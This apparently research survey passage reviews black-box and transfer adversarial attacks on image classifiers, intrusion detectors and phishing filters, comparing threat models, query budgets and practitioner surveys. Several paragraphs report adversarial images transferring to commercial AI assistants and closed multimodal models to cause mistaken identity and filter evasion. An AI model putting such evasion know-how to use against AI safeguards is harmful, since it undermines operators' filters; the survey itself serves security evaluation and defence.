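With 10,000 images, less than 1% of ImageNet's training set, the attack did as well as the one that used the whole set. By this measure, an attacker needs far less data than the full training set. But the result depends on the attack. Random resizing and padding lowered the targets' accuracy to 9.7% with the large surrogate, but left it at 17.7% with the small one. Labels weren't essential either, since a surrogate trained on 1,000 unlabelled photographs lowered accuracy to 18.1%.

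Sun and colleagues report that their attack beats the one by Li and colleagues, which they list as reducing accuracy to 29.3% on the same seven architectures. They took these figures from the 2020 paper, whose targets were about 87% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 67% for their own targets. The older attack therefore left its targets with about a third of their normal accuracy, and the newer one left about a quarter. The improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks, and the newer attacker also had 1,000 images to work with.

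Having less data was an advantage against one kind of target. Sun and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images, which was 55.6% accurate on ordinary ones. Attacks using a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet lowered its accuracy only to 48.1%, while the auto-encoder attack lowered it to 39.6% and the early-layer attack to 29.1%. Sun and colleagues had no explanation for this difference. Fenaux and colleagues also found that attacks from ordinary surrogates did little damage to defended targets, so the large surrogate may have been a poor choice, rather than the small ones being unusually good.

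In most research on transfer, the attacker has the target's training set from the start, so the research doesn't address this boundary. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 attacks and found that most had been tested with surrogates trained on the same data as the target. In all 18 tests, the surrogate and the target shared class labels.

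To measure how much this helps, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million photographs from services such as Flickr and Google. They trained surrogates on up to 25 classes, with roughly 1,000 images per class, and attacked standard ImageNet networks.

Their best attack lowered the targets' accuracy by 61.0 percentage points. When they used public ImageNet models as surrogates instead, the drop was 71.9 points. Across three combinations of architectures, sharing the data and labels increased the drop by between 4 and 11 points. The attacker's other choices had larger effects. One surrogate that distinguished two classes gave a drop of 20.5 points, three such surrogates gave 33.6, and training the same three architectures on 24 classes raised the drop to 53.9. The attacker had either both the original images and the labels or neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

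### What public models change

Li and colleagues restrict the attacker to a few images, which is realistic if nobody has published a model for the task. For ordinary photographs, an attacker can download a published model.

Contestants in the 2017 NIPS competition attacked defenses without access to them. The winning team altered each image to fool eight public ImageNet models at once. On average, its images fooled the competing defenses 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a simple one-step attack. Its success rate varied widely between defenses, falling to 14% against the most resistant one. No entry did better than 34% against the defense it did worst on.

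In the track where attackers had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label, the winners succeeded 40% of the time. They had seen no attacks transfer between models in this task, so they attacked several widely used models directly, apparently expecting other teams to have built their defenses on those models.

Attacks computed on public models have improved a great deal since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 of them under common conditions, mostly using a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and allowing changes of up to 16 steps out of 255. I-FGSM, which Li and colleagues had used on their pre-trained surrogate, fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time but fooled a vision transformer, a very different type of network, only 7.5% of the time. The best attack, OPS, fooled the transformer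 90.6% of the time. It computes gradients on many transformed and randomly disturbed versions of the image, so the result depends less on the details of one network.

These attackers had the same surrogate and the same knowledge of the target, so the 83-point difference came from the method. Adding surrogates helped less. With an attack that adds momentum to I-FGSM, using four convolutional networks as surrogates instead of one raised success on the transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%. The 2020 comparison is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker with a public model can do today.

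Jalwana and colleagues' objection also applies to Wang and colleagues' benchmark, since both the surrogate and the targets learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's classes. Forcing a particular wrong label also remains much harder than causing any wrong label. Among the attacks that transform the image during the search, the one with the best average result forced the chosen label 41.5% of the time on the vision transformer and less than 3% of the time against four of the five defenses.

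The objection is weaker when the targets are commercial systems whose makers don't publish the training data. Many attackers now use CLIP, a family of public models that learned to match photographs with captions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that standard attacks on several CLIP models transferred to commercial AI assistants, with success rates from 22% to 100% in tests of mistaken identity and filter evasion. An attacker who uses CLIP can be no-box in the usual sense without facing the shortage of data that made the problem hard for Li and colleagues.

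*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a newer attack on five closed models that take both images and text, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. The improvement ranged from 7 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 to 31 on GPT-5.6 Luna.

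The choice of public model can matter just as much. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), the task was to find the right caption for a photograph. Images altered on one CLIP model defeated another CLIP model 83.5% of the time, but defeated ALBEF, another image-text model, only 32.0% of the time. Images altered on ALBEF defeated the first CLIP model 62.3% of the time, almost twice the rate in the other direction. Similarity between the two models can't alone explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. An attacker choosing between CLIP and ALBEF as a surrogate for an unknown system could not check the choice without querying that system.

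## Sorting 164 black-box attacks by queries, feedback and data

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker has to work with. All count as "black-box", but some need only a downloaded model, while others need thousands of queries or a lot of suitable data. A paper that compares two such attacks without noting the difference can easily credit the method with an advantage that came from the extra access.

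### The four axes

| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attempt | None; allowed |
| What each query returns | The label only; scores for the k likeliest classes (top-k); scores for all classes |
| Quality of the auxiliary data | No overlap with the target's data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of the auxiliary data | Not enough to train a useful model; enough |

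An attacker who emails malware to a victim usually cannot query the victim's detector first. At the other extreme, a model may run in a secure enclave on the attacker's own computer, where its parameters are encrypted but the attacker can query it without limit.

The form of the classifier's answer affects what an attacker can learn from a query. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes might give a photograph a score of 0.60 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". The attacker wants it to answer "dog" and finds a change that raises that score to 0.05. An attacker who gets all the scores sees this progress. One who gets only the top score may see "cat" fall but can't tell which class gained, and one who gets only the label sees no change. Services with many classes tend to return the top k scores. Clarifai's models, for example, return at most 200.

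Quality refers to how much the distributions overlap, in the images or in the labels, not to whether the datasets share files. "Complete overlap" therefore covers both an attacker who has the target's training set and one who has new examples from the same source. In Biggio and Roli's notation, D and a very good D̂ fall into the same category.

Suya and colleagues do not define how much data is "enough". They suggest that an evaluator could set a threshold, such as enough data to train a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the target's. They put attackers with no data under "no overlap" and "not enough", mostly for convenience, because there is no data whose quality could be judged.

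The scheme has no axis for features or defenses. Omitting features makes sense for image classifiers, where every attacker knows the input is pixels, but it means the scheme can't describe the hidden features that mattered against Drebin.

### Where pre-trained models fit

An attacker who downloads a network benefits from its training data, even if they never see that data. Suya and colleagues account for this with a sub-axis. If an attack uses only pre-trained models, they record its initial quantity of data as zero and judge the quality by what the models were trained on. An attacker who uses one ImageNet classifier to attack another is therefore classified as having "complete overlap" and "not enough" data.

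The 2020 attack that trained a surrogate on 20 photographs is in the same cell. The sub-axis is needed to distinguish it from the other attack, whose attacker has the benefit of 1.2 million images. The sub-axis overlaps with the quantity axis because anyone with enough data can train their own models.

### Crowded and empty cells

The table counts the papers that Suya and colleagues list in each cell. Some papers appear in more than one.

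| Auxiliary data | No queries | Label only | Top-k scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, not enough | 14 | 22 | 1 | 27 |
| No overlap, enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial overlap, not enough | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial overlap, enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete overlap, not enough | 60 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Complete overlap, enough | 16 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Half of the 24 cells are empty. The most crowded cell has 60 papers, almost all on transfer attacks that start from a pre-trained model whose training data match the target's.

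Nobody had studied attackers who have plenty of data, but from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. For example, someone attacking a classifier of medical images can download ImageNet, but probably can't get a large set of scans like those it was trained on. A 2025 experiment by Jalwana and colleagues, which used up to 25 classes of photographs from the web, has since come close to covering one of these unstudied cases.

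The top-k column contains only one paper, although many commercial services return top-k results. A cell may be empty simply because researchers found it convenient to use ImageNet for both the surrogate and the target, so an empty cell doesn't show that the attack is impossible or even hard.

### An attack that did worse with more information

Suya and colleagues tried to fill the top-k gap by adapting the Square Attack, which comes from a column with more attacks. This attack changes randomly placed squares in an image and keeps the changes that improve the score. It normally uses all the scores, but the adapted version had to force a particular label using only the top label and its score.

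The attacker can't see the score for the class they want until that class is ranked first. NES, the one existing attack for this setting, therefore starts from a real image of the desired class and gradually makes it look like the original photograph, keeping the desired class ranked first throughout. Suya and colleagues did the same with the Square Attack, but they also had to let it relax its criterion for progress by halving a threshold whenever ten attempts in a row failed.

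With up to 100,000 queries, the adapted attack clearly beat NES and succeeded more than 30% of the time, a record for the setting. But for most query budgets it did worse than SignFlip, an existing attack that sees only the label. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it and run SignFlip, so the problem was that nobody had found a good way to use the score.

With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded nearly every time. An attacker who sees only the top-k scores has an intermediate amount of information, so a good method should have a success rate between those two.

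An attacker who will accept any wrong label mostly avoids this problem. Most attacks that use all the scores need only the score of the correct class, which remains the highest until the attack succeeds. How much the form of the classifier's answer matters therefore depends on the attacker's goal.

### A baseline without its rival's surrogates

The other experiment re-examined a published comparison. Tashiro and colleagues had proposed ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate models to choose promising directions for changing an image and then queries the target for all its scores. They reported that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

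Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first uses the surrogates to make an adversarial image and submits it. It runs the Square Attack only if that image fails.

| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
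| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The supposedly weaker method now needed less than a tenth as many queries as the other method. Most of the saving probably came from images that transferred at the first attempt and so needed no search. For example, if 95% of the images did so and the rest took the usual 2,317 queries, the average would be about 117.

Having the surrogates saved about 2,200 queries per image but didn't raise the Square Attack's success rate, which was already 100%. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would conclude that the surrogates were worthless, though they would look very valuable if the target allowed only 200 queries.

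### How much of the training data is enough

Suya and colleagues complained that the literature lacked studies of how attacks respond to the quantity of data. One earlier paper comes close. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, gave the attacker 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target's training images and let them query the target for labels. The attack follows a method by Papernot and colleagues:

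1. Submit the images to the target and label them with its answers.
2. Train a small convolutional network on them as the surrogate.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to make a slightly altered copy of each image, and add the copies to the set.
4. Repeat for four rounds, then attack the surrogate and submit the results to the target.

The table shows how often undefended targets misclassified images altered with a version of I-FGSM that uses momentum. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grayscale images of clothing.

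| What the attacker has | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the training images, with queries | 20.7% | 52.5% |
| 25%, with queries | 40.3% | 86.5% |
| 50%, with queries | 57.4% | 89.3% |
| 75%, with queries | 60.8% | 88.6% |
| 100%, with queries | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| 100%, without queries | 61.6% | 64.9% |

On CIFAR-10, more data helped across the whole range tested. On Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the training set worked about as well as all of it, and 600 images were enough to fool the target more than half the time. The threshold for "enough" data would therefore be quite different for the two tasks.

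Query access made up for a lot of missing data. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with queries and 75% of the images did about as well as one with all the images and no queries. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with queries and only a quarter of the images did much better than one with all the images and no queries.

However, the experiment varies the number of queries along with the amount of data. Each round doubles the number of images, so an attacker who starts with 1% of the images makes about a hundredth as many queries as one who starts with all of them. The attacker without queries trains only on the original images, so some of the benefit of querying may come from the larger training set rather than from the target's labels.

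As in earlier experiments, the choice of attack could matter more than the data. With all the CIFAR-10 training images and queries, the momentum attack fooled the target 74.1% of the time, but Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small change, succeeded only 1.4% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate of the one-step fast gradient sign method fell from 89.2% with a quarter of the images to 76.6% with all of them. Mahmood and colleagues don't explain this drop, but a single large step may work better with a rougher surrogate.

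They also tested nine defenses, and on each dataset seven of them improved accuracy under attack by less than 25 percentage points. The best, Buffer Zones, runs several classifiers on differently transformed copies of an image and rejects the image unless they all agree. Against its strongest version, the momentum attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.7% of the time when the attacker had 1% of the training images and 7.4% when the attacker had all of them. The success rates may be low partly because a rejection gives the attacker no class label, so rejected images had to be left out when training the surrogate. The defense also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 17 points.

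### What the interface gives away

The most detailed level on the feedback axis is the scores for all classes, but some systems also return explanations, such as the gradient of the score. The *SoK* on explanations (2026), by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, therefore lists what the interface discloses separately from what the attacker knows about the model.

Oksuz and colleagues cite a result by Milli et al. on attackers who can't see a model's parameters. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, such an attacker could build a copy with 95% accuracy from 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned labels.

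Other systems return a counterfactual, which is a similar input that would have received a different decision. A bank might use one to tell a rejected applicant what would have led to approval. In one study, an attacker used 1,000 such queries to build a copy that agreed with the target about 93% of the time. A counterfactual may also give an attacker most of what they need for evasion, since it shows a small change that alters the decision, but the attacker must still be able to make that change in practice.

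Explanations don't always come from the attacker's own queries. Oksuz and colleagues list five ways to get one:

- The target returns it along with its answer.
- The attacker works it out from the target's predictions, so switching off the explanation service doesn't prevent this.
- An explanation produced for someone else leaks or gets shared.
- The attacker has the privileged access of someone who trains or debugs the model.
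- The owner publishes a simpler model that explains the original one.

In the last case, the owner has in effect given the attacker a surrogate. The 25 studies in the survey are about stealing models and private data, so they don't measure how much these explanations would help an evasion attack. A copy that agrees with the target on ordinary inputs may still respond differently to adversarial ones.

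To isolate the value of an explanation, they propose the difference

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

where M is the success of attack A, o is the target's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is the attacker's auxiliary knowledge and Q is the number of queries allowed. Everything except e has to stay the same. The same subtraction would work for any other component, and the comparison between ODS-RGF and the Square Attack went wrong because it changed the method and the available surrogates together.

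### Grading the queries

Duddu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no query axis with four grades: no access, one query, k queries and unlimited queries. The grades separate an attacker limited to 200 queries from one who runs the model locally, which matters a lot when one attack needs 117 queries and another needs 2,317.

Duddu and colleagues' categories are easy to confuse with those of Suya and colleagues. Duddu and colleagues' example of a single query is evading a malware classifier on a victim's machine, where the query is the attack itself. Suya and colleagues count only queries made before the final attempt, so they would say this attacker has no query access. Duddu and colleagues also use "no overlap" to mean that the attacker's examples come from the target's distribution but include none of its training records, which Suya and colleagues would call complete overlap.

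The table places two attacks in a grid that combines these refinements, using Suya and colleagues' meaning of overlap.

| | Surrogate trained through queries | Hybrid-Square |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Mahmood and colleagues | Suya and colleagues |
| Knowledge of the target's internals | None | None |
| What the interface returns | Label | All scores |
| Interaction | k queries, several thousand in total | k queries, 117 per image on average |
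| Quality of data | Complete overlap | Complete overlap, through the pre-trained models |
| Quantity of data | 500 CIFAR-10 images (1%) | None |
| Pre-trained models | None | Four |

In the original taxonomy, these attacks are in the same row and differ only in what the queries return. The grid shows that they also use their queries differently. The first attacker queries the target to build a surrogate once and can then use it on any number of images, while the second needs new queries for every image. If the surrogate took 4,000 queries, both attackers would have used the same number after about 34 images. But the first attack fooled its target only 20.7% of the time, so it would be better only for an attacker who needs many attempts and can accept most of them failing.

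If the target also returned gradients, only the interface row would change. The attacker would still have no direct knowledge of the target's internals, but could probably build a much better surrogate.

### Is feedback knowledge?

Unlike the FAIL model, the Cagliari lists include feedback as part of the attacker's knowledge. Duddu and colleagues put the number of queries under interaction and the detail of each answer under knowledge of the model.

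Query access seems more accurately described as a means of gaining knowledge than as knowledge itself. An attacker allowed to send 10,000 queries learns nothing until they send some, and what they learn depends on which queries they send. The attacker in *Beware the Black-Box* uses the answers to label data and train a better surrogate, and θ already includes both the labelled data and the surrogate. Listing the queries as knowledge too would count the same information twice. An attacker who has the target's parameters can compute its answers without querying it, so query access adds nothing.

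Duddu and colleagues give an example of this conversion, though from a privacy attack. The attacker wanted to know whether 45% or 55% of the people in a face classifier's training data were male. The attacker was right 70% of the time using models trained independently of the target, 98% using models trained on the target's answers, and 99% if those models also shared the target's architecture. The 70% figure varied widely between runs, but accuracy rose similarly on a second dataset.

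This account fits the Square Attack less well. The attack never builds a model of the target, and the attacker learns little except that certain changes to one image lowered the score, which no entry in θ describes. The attacker can also use the feedback to decide when to stop, which no surrogate reliably indicates. When Suya and colleagues ran transfer attacks for longer than usual, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost every time and almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising, in one case from below 20% to nearly 80%. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps even though the surrogates' loss was still increasing. An attacker without queries can't tell which of these is happening.

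Some of the success that papers attribute to queries doesn't depend on feedback. The Square Attack fooled one ImageNet network about 35% of the time with its first query, which only adds random noise. An evaluator can measure what feedback contributed by subtracting the successes that came before the attacker received any.

Suya and colleagues avoid most of the double counting by recording only the data that the attacker has initially. The same rule could apply to every component, with what the attacker knows at the start listed separately from how many queries they may make and what each one returns. Two attackers with identical entries can still end up with very different knowledge, because one may choose more informative queries.

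## What attackers know about deployed systems

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what the attacker knew and how many queries the target would answer. For a deployed classifier, both depend on who runs it, where it runs and who sees its output.

### Five kinds of power over an intrusion detector

A network intrusion detector monitors an organization's traffic for signs of a break-in. Many now use machine learning as well as lists of known attack patterns. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who has already infected a computer inside the network and wants to keep using it unnoticed. They rate this attacker's "power" over five elements, and the last column shows the combination they consider most realistic.

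| Element | Possible levels | Most realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, read, write | None |
| Feature set | None, partial, full | Partial |
| Detection model | None, partial, full | None |
| Oracle (feedback on the attacker's inputs) | None, limited, unlimited | None |
| Manipulation depth | Raw traffic, feature values | Raw traffic |

"Power" covers both knowledge and capability. An attacker who can read the training data can train a similar detector, and one who can write to it can poison the detector. Both kinds of access are hard to get, because an organization that builds its own detector usually keeps the data on a restricted machine, and a vendor keeps its data on its own network. But an attacker who broke into a vendor could use what they found against all of its customers.

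The features are easier to guess. Detectors all work from packets or from summaries of connections, such as their duration and bytes carried, so their feature sets overlap. An expert can probably name some features, but rarely all. Even someone with the raw training data might not know the full set, because some systems don't compute features until just before training.

The detection model is the trained classifier, so it includes both the algorithm and the parameters. It runs on one of the best-protected machines in the network. Apruzzese and colleagues add that an attacker who controlled that machine would have more direct ways to avoid detection than adversarial inputs.

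Manipulation depth concerns where the attacker makes the change. If a detector uses the duration of a connection, a researcher running an experiment can increase that number directly. A real attacker has to rewrite the malware so that it sends packets later, which may change other features too. To edit the number directly, the attacker would have to take over the part of the detector that computes it.

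### Why feedback is hard to get

An intrusion detector typically sends its alerts to an administrator's console, and the infected computer receives no reply. If the computer's traffic still gets through an hour later, the detector may have missed it, or the administrator may not have read the alert yet. If the administrator eventually blocks the computer, the attacker can't easily tell which connection gave it away.

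Querying the system is also risky because each query adds suspicious network traffic that other defenses may notice. A careful attacker therefore has to spread the queries over days or weeks.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe three situations in which an attacker could still see the detector's decisions:

- The detector is connected to a system that blocks traffic automatically. The attacker can check which messages reach a computer outside the network, but has to know that this detector is responsible for the blocking.
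- The attacker gains access to the detector's logs or console, which is unlikely.
- The organization uses a commercial product. The attacker can buy a copy and query it without limit in a private lab, but must first find out which product it is and then imitate the target's network and settings.

Attackers may also get indirect feedback. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, consider attackers who watch response times, packet delays and resource use instead of verdicts. Their defense slightly alters the traffic features that the attacker seems to be exploiting, so that the attacker draws the wrong conclusions. How much such an attacker could learn depends on how closely those signals follow the detector's decisions.

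A 2019 attack by Aiken and Scott-Hayward fits the most realistic combination in every row. Their attacker knew some of the features but had no training data, no access to the model and no feedback. The attacker altered the contents of real packets to shift those features, which lowered the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%.

That is a serious loss for the defender, but it may not be enough for an intruder who needs many connections. If the detector caught each connection independently with 70% probability, five in a row would escape only about 0.2% of the time. But the results for similar connections are probably correlated, so an alteration that works once may keep working.

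An attack by Wu and colleagues from the same year gave the attacker feedback as well. A program trained by reinforcement learning added redundant data to a botnet's packets and evaded detection in almost 80% of cases, using a few dozen queries. The two studies used different detectors and data, so the difference between their results doesn't show how much the feedback helped. But the second attack requires one of the three sources of feedback.

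The attackers who reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser could test pages on their own copy of it, because every user had one.

### What attackers have done in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared the attackers in research papers with those that companies encounter. The group included researchers from Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against such attacks, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

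Most of the defense papers assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge, while attack papers increasingly limited what the attacker knew. Nearly all of them considered only knowledge of a single model. Real attackers face a system in which the model is one component. An attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know how the system prepares inputs for the model has only limited knowledge of the target.

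Facebook's defenses against spam are an example. They have four layers:

1. The first looks for automated activity, which also stops attackers who send many queries in a short time.
2. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The third looks for unusual behavior, such as acting too fast.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, and this is where the deep learning models that researchers usually attack are most useful.

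A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The response may be a ban, a deleted post, a test to prove the user is human, or no immediate response, and it may differ when the same post is submitted again. A spammer with the exact weights of the content classifier could still fail at the first layer. Biggio and Roli's vector would need an entry for each layer to describe what this spammer doesn't know.

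In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures to find out whether real attackers use the methods in research papers. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use these methods, since a company may not notice an evasion attack or may choose not to report it.

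They then examined a commercial phishing detector that compares the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most-targeted sites and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo.

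The 100 pages used simple tricks, most commonly changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. To use these tricks, a phisher needs a rough idea of what the detector looks at but doesn't need to know its parameters or training data. Feedback was also slow, because a phisher would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait to see whether the page appeared on its blocklist.

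However, the researchers could find only attacks that had left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed an attacker who pushed the score far into the benign region, as Biggio and colleagues recommended in 2013. They also judged screenshots by eye, and gradient-based changes to an image can be hard to see. When Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) presented the work, they asked in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

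The third case study was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could get the detectors' scores for any page but had no information about how the detectors worked. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages.

| Place | Queries | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 |
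| Second | 343 | 41 |
| Third | 608 | 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 or earlier |

The first- and third-placed contestants relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than a copy of the detectors. The ranking favored those who used few queries, but the third-placed contestant, working alone, finished a month before the two winners. An attacker who cares more about time than queries might prefer that contestant's approach.

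More recent evidence also suggests that attackers may not need to know the classifier. *PhishLumos* (2025) examined 6,020 phishing addresses verified by analysts at Japan's national computer emergency team between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated scanners often failed to retrieve the phishing content, which *PhishLumos* links to evasive tactics. An attacker who can recognize a scanner can show it a harmless page and show victims the real one, without knowing anything about the classifier behind the scanner. Some of the failures may have had other causes, such as sites that had already gone offline.

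### What companies let outsiders see

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked practitioners which parts of their AI systems third parties could access. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI answered an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, though 70 completed only part of it. Just over half had models in production. The table shows the share of participants who said that each part of their system was or wasn't accessible to third parties. The rest gave another answer or none.

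| | Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

In the most common combination, at 32.8%, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but had access to neither the model nor the data. PDFrate's public website worked this way. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% accepted inputs without showing the outputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave them the access needed for a black-box evasion attack.

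Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allow with the number that attacks need, using a survey of 11 black-box attacks.

| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | Not covered |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
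| Unlimited | 15.6% | Not applicable |

They conclude that research concentrates on a range that is rare in practice. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on any system that allows more, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. Adding up the rows shows that such an attack would be possible against between 24% and 29% of the participants' systems. Reducing the requirement to fewer than 100 queries could make up to another 15.5% vulnerable.

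These figures describe the access that practitioners knew about, so they don't include stolen models or accidental leaks. The participants came mostly from the researchers' contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, and three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Participants also answered a question about how secret the system's input encoding was, but their answers were too uninformative to use. The survey therefore doesn't show how often attackers know the features, although secret features made a large difference in some of the earlier experiments.

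Other answers suggest that outsiders can approximate much of what they can't access. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, and an attacker could use any public ones as surrogates. Among participants who kept their training data private, about 17% had collected more than half of it from public sources, where an attacker could find the same or similar examples.

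### Is perfect knowledge a realistic assumption?

*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) reports that most research on attacking intrusion detectors still assumes the attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its training data. Ennaji and colleagues call such attacks unrealistic because outsiders can't see the internals of a deployed detector. They worry that defenses designed against all-knowing attackers will fail against real ones.

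*PLAA* (2026) goes further and assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor its features. This assumption may be too strict, since Apruzzese and colleagues (2021) think an attacker is unlikely to know nothing about the features.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are simple changes to the traffic that need no knowledge of the model and no queries. If so, resource-intensive defenses against gradient-based attacks would bring little benefit. The paper cites the lack of evidence that real intruders compute gradients, but the main case study behind that observation was about phishing pages, not intrusions. What an attacker learns about a model may also go out of date. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023)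 considers evasion especially impractical against dynamic detectors, whose models change over time.

The critics' claim that anyone with access to the detector would have no need for evasion is probably right when an organization builds the detector and runs it on its own protected machine. The claim is much weaker for models that organizations distribute. A 2021 study by Sun and colleagues found that 41% of mobile apps that use machine learning did not protect their models at all, so anyone who installed one could copy the model. Google has published Magika, Gmail's file classifier. An attacker may also steal a model from a vendor or get it from an employee without controlling the machine on which the target runs it, and would then still need to evade the model.

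An attacker doesn't necessarily need the exact parameters either. Attacks on PDFrate and Magika that used surrogate models came close to the results of attacks with perfect knowledge. Ennaji and colleagues object that attacks on network traffic classifiers frequently fail to transfer, because feature distributions and the relationships between features vary. The successful transfers in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* don't settle the question, because the surrogates were trained on the target's own training data. Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders could get the training data of only 6.6% of the practitioners they surveyed.

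Another argument for white-box tests is that their results don't depend on keeping the system's details secret. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests neural networks against an attacker with complete knowledge and states that models which withstand this attacker "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". This would be true if the test found the best possible attack, but white-box tests of image and PDF detectors have sometimes missed it.

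Besides giving its attacker the parameters, the same test lets the attacker change feature values directly, which real intruders can't do because they have to alter traffic. The test may exaggerate the danger by allowing changes that are impossible in practice, though it may also understate the danger because its search is imperfect.

A test that relies on secrecy can become outdated without any change to the classifier, for example if a company publishes the model, raises its query limit or starts returning scores. Grosse and colleagues advise against basing a security assessment on settings that are so easy to change. They also found no relationship between how much practitioners knew about AI security and how much access their systems gave. Many companies may therefore be keeping their models private for reasons other than security, and could open them up without considering the risk.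 *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites interviews with 72 participants that found low awareness of such threats, because practitioners put functionality first.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* accepts perfect knowledge as a research assumption, but points out that companies have limited budgets and have to deal with the most likely attacks first. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar argument in a 2022 discussion that the paper reproduces. He thought computing an adversarial example was easy compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature that defenders could block. If he is right, giving criminals the parameters of a malware detector would save them relatively little work.

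Battista Biggio, whose group developed the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, replied that attacks on isolated models can still expose weaknesses worth fixing, even if they wouldn't get past a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two were talking about different attackers. Sophos has to stop large-scale attacks, in which a repeated pattern soon gives the attacker away, while many research papers are about someone trying to get a single file or message through. Knowing the parameters could help that attacker avoid a failed attempt that would alert the victim.
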